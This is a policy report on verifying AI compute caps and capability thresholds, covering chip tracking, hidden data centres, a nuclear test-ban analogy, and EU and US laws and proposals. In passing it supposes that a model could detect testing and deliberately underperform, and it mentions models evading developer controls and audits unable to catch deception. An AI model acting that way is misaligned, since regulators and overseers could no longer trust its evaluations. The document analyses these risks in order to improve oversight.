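Leaving out a whole training run is much more serious than giving a rough count for a declared one. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips, running at 40% of their top speed, performs about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year. If the developer can't account for 1% of that, the missing compute would be enough for a training run above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The list of runs therefore has to be nearly complete, even if the count for each declared run is rough.

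### Following chips from the factory

A rival state would want its own evidence of how many chips the other side has. New chips are the easier ones to count. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three companies make the fast memory AI chips need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few sites could therefore record each new chip and follow it to a declared data centre.

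Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's approximately 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. The data centres that Epoch AI has identified hold only 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large data centres.

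A trusted server could help to verify a chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is less than 1,500 km away, and using several servers can narrow down the area. Ansari expects a software version to be feasible soon. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) are less optimistic about location tracking built into the hardware, which *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* places among methods without a working prototype.

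### Finding hidden data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably reveal data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts (MW), if nobody has tried to hide them. The main evidence is a 2025 computer program that recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. The table describes sites of three sizes, measured in H100 equivalents. The last column assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 40% of its top speed.

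| Chips | Power | Signs outside the building | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling plant, unusual for a building of this size | 1 month |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 10 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | None, and the site fits in a 12-metre container | 8 years |

Electricity records have a similar limit. A constant load of 10 MW is unusual, but millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as a 100-chip site. Deliberate concealment makes both methods less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the largest would be hard to hide.

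Better algorithms make the search harder each year. If the compute needed for a capability falls 10-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's central estimate, a developer that needs 10,000 chips for a month today will need 1,000 next year and 100 the year after. A treaty could therefore start with sites that satellites can recognise, but within a year or two depend on finding sites that they can't.

### Telling training from other work

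Companies use the same chips to train models and to run finished ones. Ansari reports that programs using signals such as power consumption, network traffic and chip activity have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. Nobody has systematically tested these programs against users who disguise their work. False alarms would be a problem even if no one did. If 10 of 1,000 jobs are training and a program misclassifies 5% of training jobs and 5% of other jobs, it will flag nine or ten training jobs and about 50 others.

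A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would let inspectors slow the connections between chips, so that operators could run existing models but not train large ones. Slowing connections works only while training requires fast ones. According to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

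Ansari summarises Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal for checking the training itself. Software built into each chip would regularly save a copy of the model's parameters and calculate its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the copy. Inspectors would collect these hashes from a sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a training record that matched them. The two sides would check the record on a cluster that both trusted, for instance by repeating part of the training to see whether it led from one saved copy to the next.

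Sampling would save inspectors a great deal of work. If 1% of a country's chips took part in a secret training run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them with 95% probability, however many chips the country had. But inspectors can only sample chips they know about. Shavit left the design of secure and efficient checks to later research, and Ansari still rated them as needing research in 2026.

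More recent proposals combine several kinds of evidence. Baker and colleagues describe six: security features inside chips, devices that record traffic between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each could in principle help to answer all four of their questions. Baker and colleagues expect that developers could get around the three technical methods until researchers have improved them considerably. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin much sooner, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops one technical part of such a system, a record of all the data entering and leaving a cluster, but does not address undeclared clusters.

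The table combines assessments by Ansari, Barnett and colleagues, and Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Task | Method | State in 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Count chips at declared sites | Inspections | Ready |
| Follow new chips | Shipment records from manufacturers | Ready |
| Find large undeclared sites | Satellites | Works above about 10 MW without concealment |
| Recognise training | Power, network and chip activity | Works with cooperative users |
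| Locate a single chip | Timed signals | Feasible soon in software |
| Measure each chip's compute | Tamper-resistant meter | No working prototype |
| Prove how a developer trained a model | Shavit's scheme and similar ones | Needs research |
| Find small hidden sites | Intelligence and informants | Unsolved |

Ansari cites an estimate that a tamper-resistant meter would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. Even if compute efficiency only tripled each year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 400-fold in five and a half years, the shortest total time under that estimate. Until such tools exist, inspectors who can't tell what chips are doing could require the owner to switch them off, then check that they have no power. This method is reliable, but it also stops all permitted work on those chips.

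### Chips outside the system

All of these checks are weaker for chips that never enter the official records. Barnett notes that smuggled chips may leave no sales or shipping documents, and that governments expecting a treaty might stockpile chips before it takes effect. Developers might also spread one training run across many small sites, each below the size that inspectors monitor.

Military data centres are a separate problem, because a government may refuse to admit foreign inspectors even if it is obeying the rules. Its rivals then have no good way to tell whether it is hiding a violation. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite deep distrust. But Barnett doubts that today's leaders would accept the same for AI unless they believed the alternative was a race to catastrophe.

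### Checking a capability score

An inspector checking a capability threshold first has to know which model they are testing. A developer could submit a weaker version or improve the model after the test. Comparing hashes can show that the tested and released models have the same parameters, but it can't detect capability gains from better prompts, new tools or longer running time.

The inspector also needs to know about models that the developer has not released. Barnett warns that otherwise a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. One way to find an undeclared model is to look for a large amount of compute that no declared model explains. Verifying a capability limit therefore requires many of the same checks as verifying a compute limit, and a developer with a hidden data centre can evade either limit.

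During a test, the developer doesn't want anyone to copy its model, and the inspector doesn't want the developer to see the questions and train the model to pass. Confidential computing, a security feature of some chips, could help protect both the model and the questions. It runs an agreed program on both sides' encrypted data and releases only a small result, such as pass or fail. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and the organisation OpenMined, but they expect that a capable attacker could break current versions of the technology.

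Confidential computing suits fixed tests best, but good elicitation usually requires testers to see how a model fails and then adjust their prompts and tools. Baker and colleagues note that this kind of testing is harder to keep confidential when people do it. An inspector who can explore the model freely will measure its abilities better but may also learn how to build one like it. A developer might accept that risk with its own government's testers but is much less likely to accept it with a rival government's.

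Barnett and colleagues consider outside evaluations technically ready, and some already take place. The UK institute tests models before release, but Ansari notes that it does so by agreement with developers, not by legal right. Outside reviewers have also examined how Anthropic reached some of its safety decisions. Ansari describes a four-level scale of assurance for AI audits, whose highest level includes short-notice inspections and continuous monitoring designed to catch deception. That level is not yet feasible, according to the researchers who proposed the scale, so audits today are better at finding honest mistakes than at detecting deception.

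### When honest testers disagree

Suppose two evaluators test the same model on separate sets of 100 tasks. The threshold is 65%, and the model's true level is 70%. Each evaluator has about a 12% chance of scoring the model below the threshold, so about a fifth of the time one will clear the model and the other won't. Using different test software can widen the gap between their scores, as METR found when it changed its own.

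The two sides can reduce such disputes by agreeing on the tasks, tools and number of attempts before the test. Their scores will then usually be closer, but both may be too low if the agreed setup is poor. Agreeing in advance also lets the developer prepare for that specific test.

### A limit on nuclear explosions

The United States and the Soviet Union limited an output they could measure only roughly. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 barred both countries from underground nuclear tests with a yield, or explosive energy, above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. They also agreed to allow for one or two slight, accidental breaches a year. Neither ratified the treaty until 1990, but both said they observed the limit from 1976.

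American seismic stations outside the Soviet Union recorded the waves from each explosion, and scientists converted their strength into an estimate of yield. van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain that officials put the error at a factor of two. For an explosion of 150 kilotons, 95% of estimates would then be between 75 and 300. The conversion used this formula:

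magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + bias correction

The numbers A and B came from American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. Hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of a seismic wave's energy, while the colder rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmits it well. An explosion of the same size therefore looked larger in Kazakhstan than in Nevada. American scientists had seen a similar effect in 1965, when the waves from an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska suggested a yield of 300 kilotons.

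From 1976 some Soviet tests appeared to be well over the limit. In 1977 a US Air Force panel agreed that the estimates needed a bias correction, but it chose one only about half as large as the data suggested because it did not want to underestimate Soviet tests. According to *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (Sykes, 1991), a 150-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan would have looked like one of about 420 kilotons with no correction and one of 250 kilotons with half the correction.

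The US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations for most of the 1980s. Some critics thought even the smaller correction was too generous. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* accused President Carter's administration of adopting that correction to avoid challenging the Soviet Union.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, found no sign of cheating. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests, depending on the method, had a best estimate above the 150-kiloton limit. The same methods put about as many American tests over the limit. Random error would produce this pattern if both countries tested up to the limit and neither exceeded it.

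According to the study, a country could not have used random error to cheat, because it could not predict whether an error would make a test look smaller or larger. If the factor-of-two uncertainty had been entirely random, a single test of 200 kilotons would have had about a one-in-five chance of appearing legal. The average of ten such tests would have been accurate to within a factor of about 1.25, which is enough to reveal the excess. Averaging does not reduce bias, which is why the argument over the correction lasted so long.

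In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure one of its nuclear explosions on site. The teams lowered a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and how fast it shortened gave the yield to within a claimed factor of 1.3. For the Soviet test, Sykes cites press reports of an American reading of 115 kilotons and a Soviet reading of 122. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated 113 kilotons from seismic waves, using the larger bias correction. The close match was good evidence for that correction.

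On-site cables measured the American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the treaty's limit, while the Soviet news agency TASS reported that seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. The excess was within the cables' claimed error, so the readings did not show that the United States had broken the treaty.

The two governments agreed on new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the rules allow on-site measurement of tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The US government's compliance report for 1990 no longer accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Sykes concluded that all the tests at the Kazakhstan site from 1976 to mid-1988 were consistent with the limit, but could not rule out that some had exceeded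 it by 10% or less.

Van der Vink and Paine argue that American officials who opposed further limits on testing had exaggerated the seismic errors, and that well-calibrated seismic stations would have been about as accurate as the cables. They were not neutral, since Paine worked for an environmental group that had installed its own seismic stations around the Soviet test site. But the Office of Technology Assessment also found that calibration could make the two methods about equally accurate.

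### Calibrating an AI test

One explosion of known size could improve the estimates for many others because the rock under a test site stays the same. AI evaluators could try something similar by having both sides test a model that both can study fully, such as an open-weight one. If one side's scores were consistently 10 points lower, that side would know its setup was weaker. But a correction based on one model may not work for another.

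AI evaluations are also harder to monitor than nuclear tests because a developer can run an evaluation privately as often as it likes and report only the lowest score. A country could not do this with nuclear tests, since seismic stations detected every explosion anywhere near the yield limit.

### A reliable count or a relevant score

Baker and colleagues caution that verifying compliance with a technical rule does not show that the rule prevents the harm that worries governments. This gap is the main weakness of a compute limit. Inspectors might confirm that two developers each used exactly 10²⁵ FLOP and still know little about which model was more dangerous, given the 41-fold spread in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found. A score on tasks close to real misuse is more informative, but a rival state may be unable to confirm that the score belongs to the right model, that the testers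 did their best, or that the model performed as well as it could.

A domestic regulator can reduce these problems by placing its own testers inside the company and protecting employees who report cheating. The measurement errors discussed earlier may then matter more than the risk of fraud. Rival states will find it harder to get this access, but they can look for chips, buildings and power use from outside. This favours a compute limit as long as dangerous training needs a large site.

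### Proving that a model is gone

If inspectors find a model over the limit, they may demand its deletion, but they cannot tell from the deletion of one copy whether others exist. Barnett notes that the parameters of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Destroying a missile, by contrast, reduces the stockpile, as it did when the Soviet Union destroyed its SS-20s under a 1987 treaty with the United States.

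A developer that has deleted every copy of a model's parameters may be unable to prove it, even with tamper-proof logs of the training. Barnett explains that someone might still extract the parameters through a side-channel attack, which recovers data from physical signals such as a chip's power use. The developer has the best opportunity to do this because it controls the hardware.

Inspectors would then have to look for anyone running the model. Running it may take only a few chips, and even a site with 100 chips has no distinctive signs outside. Barnett recommends monitoring how the developer uses its chips and watching for attempts to move the parameters elsewhere, but someone may have moved a copy before the monitoring began.

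## How do current laws and proposals use the two kinds of limit?

Lawmakers in the EU and the United States use training compute to trigger duties such as testing and reporting, and leave most decisions about whether a model is dangerous to whoever runs the tests. No law in either place caps training compute. Compute caps and tradable compute permits exist only as proposals.

### Compute triggers

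The EU's AI Act uses training compute as a proxy for capability. According to *Article 51* (European Commission, text as of July 2026), a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which officials can judge using benchmarks and other technical tools. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* says a developer should notify the authorities within two weeks of passing the trigger or learning that a model will pass it. The developer can then try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. To do so, it has to show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no such risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If the evidence is too weak, the extra duties stay in place, under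 the text of Article 52 that the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces. Since the developer has to prove its case, a noisy test makes the presumption harder to rebut.

The Commission can also designate a model below the trigger, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* lists criteria for this, including the number of parameters and the size or quality of the training data. Evaluations can therefore correct a classification based on compute in both directions, but for a model below the trigger, this happens only if someone thinks to test it.

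US Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, set a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Developers above it had to tell the government about current and planned training, describe how they protected the model from theft, and share the results of safety tests (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state laws and federal bills still use the figure.

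California's SB 53 uses training compute to decide which developers must publish a report on each new model. Those developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53* (2025). IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, reports that New York's RAISE Act has the same revenue threshold.

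In Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would require developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to submit them for government testing before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would require risk frameworks, incident reports and outside audits. It was waiting for a committee hearing in September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) proposes a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but only for developers that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

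| Law or proposal | Trigger | Status in December 2026 | Who can change the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force | The European Commission |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Revoked | Nobody |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force | The state legislature |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The state legislature |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | 10²⁶ | Bill | Congress, if the Energy Secretary proposes a change |
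| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ | Bill | A Commerce Department official could raise it, but only Congress could lower it |
| Anthropic's framework | 10²⁵ | Proposal | A government agency would review it every year |

### Why start with compute?

Heim and Koessler recommend compute as a first filter because developers can calculate it easily and estimate it before training begins, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it. A compute threshold also spares small companies, which can't afford training runs large enough to reach it. But Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, so they would use evaluations to decide which safeguards a model needs. A regulator could require some precautions based on compute alone, as long as it could remove them if they proved unnecessary.

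Transformer's 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that testing every new model would burden start-ups and waste effort on models that are very unlikely to be dangerous. Noisy tests strengthen this argument. Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year, 10 of them dangerous, and the test is wrong about one model in ten. Testing them all would clear one dangerous model and restrict 99 safe ones. If 50 of the models, including nine of the dangerous ones, are above a compute trigger and the regulator tests only those, the regulator would miss about two dangerous models, one of them untested, but would restrict only about four safe ones.

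The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that training compute is a questionable proxy for risk and that compute thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what the thresholds are for and how existing rules use them. Their reply answers the first objection well, because a filter only has to catch the dangerous models, not rank them.

Hooker's second objection has held up better. Heim and Koessler thought the link between compute and risk might weaken gradually, but if the compute needed for a given capability falls 10-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a fixed compute threshold could start to miss dangerous models within a year or two.

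Heim and Koessler also advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% and they saw no evidence that capability depended on the combined total. Lawmakers in the EU and California included later training, which now looks like the better choice because developers have moved much more of their compute to post-training. But counting later training doesn't solve the problem of a model like o1, which improved greatly with little extra training compute.

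When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked whether a threshold should depend on compute or on a system's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses compute to select developers and requires the largest of them to assess their models' risks.

### Triggers that can only go up

A compute threshold that is too high misses efficient models, and California's lawmakers removed two ways to correct that mistake from SB 53. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), they excluded models below the threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, the Department of Technology will send recommendations to the legislature each year, starting by January 2027. Until the legislature acts, the law does not cover a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations,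 even if tests suggest it is dangerous.

Under the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a Commerce Department official would review the trigger at least every two years and could raise it but not lower it. The official would still have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower it. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. In two years it would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP if efficiency tripled each year, or 2 × 10²⁴ if it grew 10-fold a year. Both are well below the bill's trigger.

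There are also good reasons to raise a trigger. Heim and Koessler mention that models just above it may prove harmless, and that falling costs may bring smaller companies over it, for which the duties are a heavy burden. The bill therefore lets the official reduce false alarms but not misses.

### Compute caps

A trigger becomes a cap if developers need permission to exceed it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) outlines how rules like the US order could develop this way. At first, developers would only have to notify the government of a large training run. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment before starting, and eventually they might need a regulator's approval. Regulators could also use independent evaluations to decide whether to allow a model's release. Approval before training would have to rely on a forecast of the model's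 capability, because there would be no finished model to test.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025) contains a fixed cap and would also let inspectors slow the connections between chips. Barnett describes a regime based on it. States would ban training above a set amount of compute and move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would also restrict research that weakens the cap, such as work on better general-purpose algorithms or on training across many sites. People could keep using existing models.

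The research restrictions target growth in compute efficiency, the cap's main source of error. If efficiency stopped growing, the cap's safety margin in the earlier model would last indefinitely.

Barnett suggests that governments could enforce the restrictions by tracking researchers and interviewing them about their work. Enforcement would be easier because relatively few people can advance the frontier, but some of them could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. Barnett adds that restrictions on people would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research. Anthropic expects future models to double the pace of its research and development. If efficiency kept growing, the treaty's members would have to lower the cap.

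In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips that would stop training runs above a compute cap. They reject capability tests as the main limit because tests can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of, but they would use tests to adjust the cap. If a new model matched an older one on a broad set of tests while using less compute, that would be a reason to lower the cap.

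Suppose the cap is 10²⁵ FLOP, and a new model gets the same score as an older one with a quarter of the compute. Regulators would lower the cap to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the test understates both models equally, the errors cancel and this is still the right adjustment. But if the new model detects that it is being tested and performs as if it had half its real efficiency, the true gain is 8-fold and the cap should be 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The adjusted cap is therefore too high whenever the test understates newer models by more than older ones.

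Random error also affects the comparison. If each score has a random error of 0.3 powers of ten, as assumed earlier, the difference between two scores has a typical error of 0.42 powers of ten, or a factor of about 2.7. Comparing many models would reduce this error. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that the cap would need a substantial safety margin until evaluations improve. They suggest that an expert panel revise it regularly and that regulators be able to act quickly, as the European Commission can with its trigger.

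### Capability thresholds

California's SB 53 requires large developers to have capability thresholds but lets them choose the levels and the tests. Each developer must publish a framework describing how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what safeguards it then applies. The developer must follow this framework but can change it if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

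The main error here is underestimating a model's abilities in testing, and the developer is in the best position to find it. The law bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and the developer made them in good faith. A developer that honestly misses a dangerous ability because it used poor prompts would probably not break that rule. The developer must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, so the public can at least see whether anyone else checked.

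The FRONTIER Act would add an independent check for the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, each would have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether the developer's safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier would need to estimate the benefits as well as the risk, so its errors could be larger than those of a capability test alone.

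Verifiers would have a strong reason to avoid misses. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had warned of the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. The bill has no similar penalty for being too strict. But developers would hire the verifiers, which could make verifiers more lenient.

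Anthropic calls one form of this problem "evaluator shopping", where a developer asks several evaluators and uses the most favourable result. The developer gains in the same way as one that repeats a test and keeps the lowest score. Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random.

If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one. If the developer challenged the order, the Secretary would have to justify it. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to act before a catastrophe is imminent.

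In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic was pitching lawmakers a draft bill that would make it harder to block a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to block the model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

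The government would have to prove the danger, so noisy tests would favour the developer. Even a perfect capability test can't show that a risk is imminent, because it measures what a model can do, and harm also depends on who is about to use it. The government would need other evidence, such as intelligence about a planned attack.

Under one option in Anthropic's June framework, a government agency could seek to stop a developer from releasing further models if the developer had not completed the required evaluation, or if the evaluator had too little time or access. This would give developers a reason to support thorough testing.

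Both bills would also limit powers the government has already used. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that US export controls interrupted access to two Anthropic models from 12 to 30 June 2026. The draft bill would bar every other department from suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act would make the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders the only way federal officials could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. These rules would protect developers from hasty decisions but leave fewer officials able to respond if evaluators missed a danger.

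### Compute permits priced by risk

Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, an article for the World Economic Forum, proposes a market that combines a compute cap with evaluations. A regulator would cap the total compute for high-stakes training runs and issue permits that developers could trade. Independent evaluations would help to set a risk multiplier. A developer with weak safeguards would need more permits for the same training run than one with strong safeguards. Its cost would be

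cost per unit of compute = permit price × risk multiplier

Suppose a permit costs $10 million and covers 10²⁵ FLOP at a multiplier of 1. A developer whose multiplier should be 2 would pay $20 million for each 10²⁵ FLOP, so a budget of $400 million would buy 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If evaluators underestimate the risk and set the multiplier at 1.6, the cost falls to $16 million and the same budget buys 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer still uses 40 permits but trains with 25% more compute than the regulator would have allowed for that level of risk.

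The regulator might not detect the mistake from the permit price, even if evaluators made it for every developer. Companies with fixed budgets would keep buying the same number of permits at $10 million each, while their total compute rose by 25%. If companies needed a fixed amount of compute, they would need a fifth fewer permits and the price would fall, which the regulator could easily mistake for weaker demand.

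Under a permit system, a small evaluation error would cause only a small error in what a developer pays, whereas under a threshold one point can decide whether a company may release a model. But every developer would gain from a lower risk score, while under a threshold it is mainly those close to it who gain. Developers would also need permits before training, when evaluators can't yet fully test the model, so the first multiplier would have to depend on the developer's earlier models and its planned safeguards.

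In a carbon market, it doesn't matter who emits each tonne of carbon dioxide, because every tonne has the same effect on the climate. But one very large training run may be more dangerous than many small ones that use the same total compute. A regulator worried about a single dangerous model would therefore need to limit individual runs as well as total compute, since one developer could otherwise buy a large share of the permits and use them all on one run.

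Christoph notes that the EU's carbon market started with too many permits and that prices crashed before regulators tightened the cap. A compute market would repeatedly end up with too many permits as efficiency improved. If efficiency grew 10-fold in a year, the same number of permits would allow models that would have needed ten times as much compute a year earlier. The regulator could issue fewer permits to offset this, and could correct individual multipliers after new evaluations. Christoph presents permits as one layer of regulation alongside evaluations and incident reports, and warns that developers might split up training runs to avoid the rules.

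### Rules on how companies manage risk

If neither compute nor test scores are a good guide to danger, a regulator can set rules for how companies manage risk. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) called this management-based regulation. They argued that it suits industries where results are hard to measure and companies differ too much for one technical rule to fit them all. Food-safety rules, for example, can require producers to work out where contamination might occur and monitor those points.

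The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 takes this approach. Six companies signed it (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both.

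*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to each form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Under the accord, auditors check whether a company's controls and monitoring work as the company intended. An auditor might confirm that the company ran every planned evaluation and acted on the scores, but miss that poor prompts had made the model look weak. The accord does not specify a common auditor or testing method, so some auditors may also look more closely than others. If an auditor finds a problem, the board committee is responsible for making sure the company fixes it. The accord gives the government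 no legal power to step in if the committee does nothing.

Some lawmakers want to make audits compulsory. Illinois legislators passed a bill, SB 315, that differs from the California and New York laws mainly by requiring independent audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Under the FRONTIER Act, a yearly audit would check whether a large developer had followed its own framework, while a licensed verifier would judge whether a very large developer's framework was adequate. Judging adequacy is harder than checking compliance, but only the former could expose a poor test.

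It is unclear who could do this work. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no mature system of independent evaluators yet, and suggests government or pooled funding to build one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes an OpenAI proposal to make the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation the government's main evaluator of frontier models. A public evaluator that tested several companies' models in the same way could notice when one company's scores were unusually low for its training compute, which an auditor with a single client would have trouble noticing.
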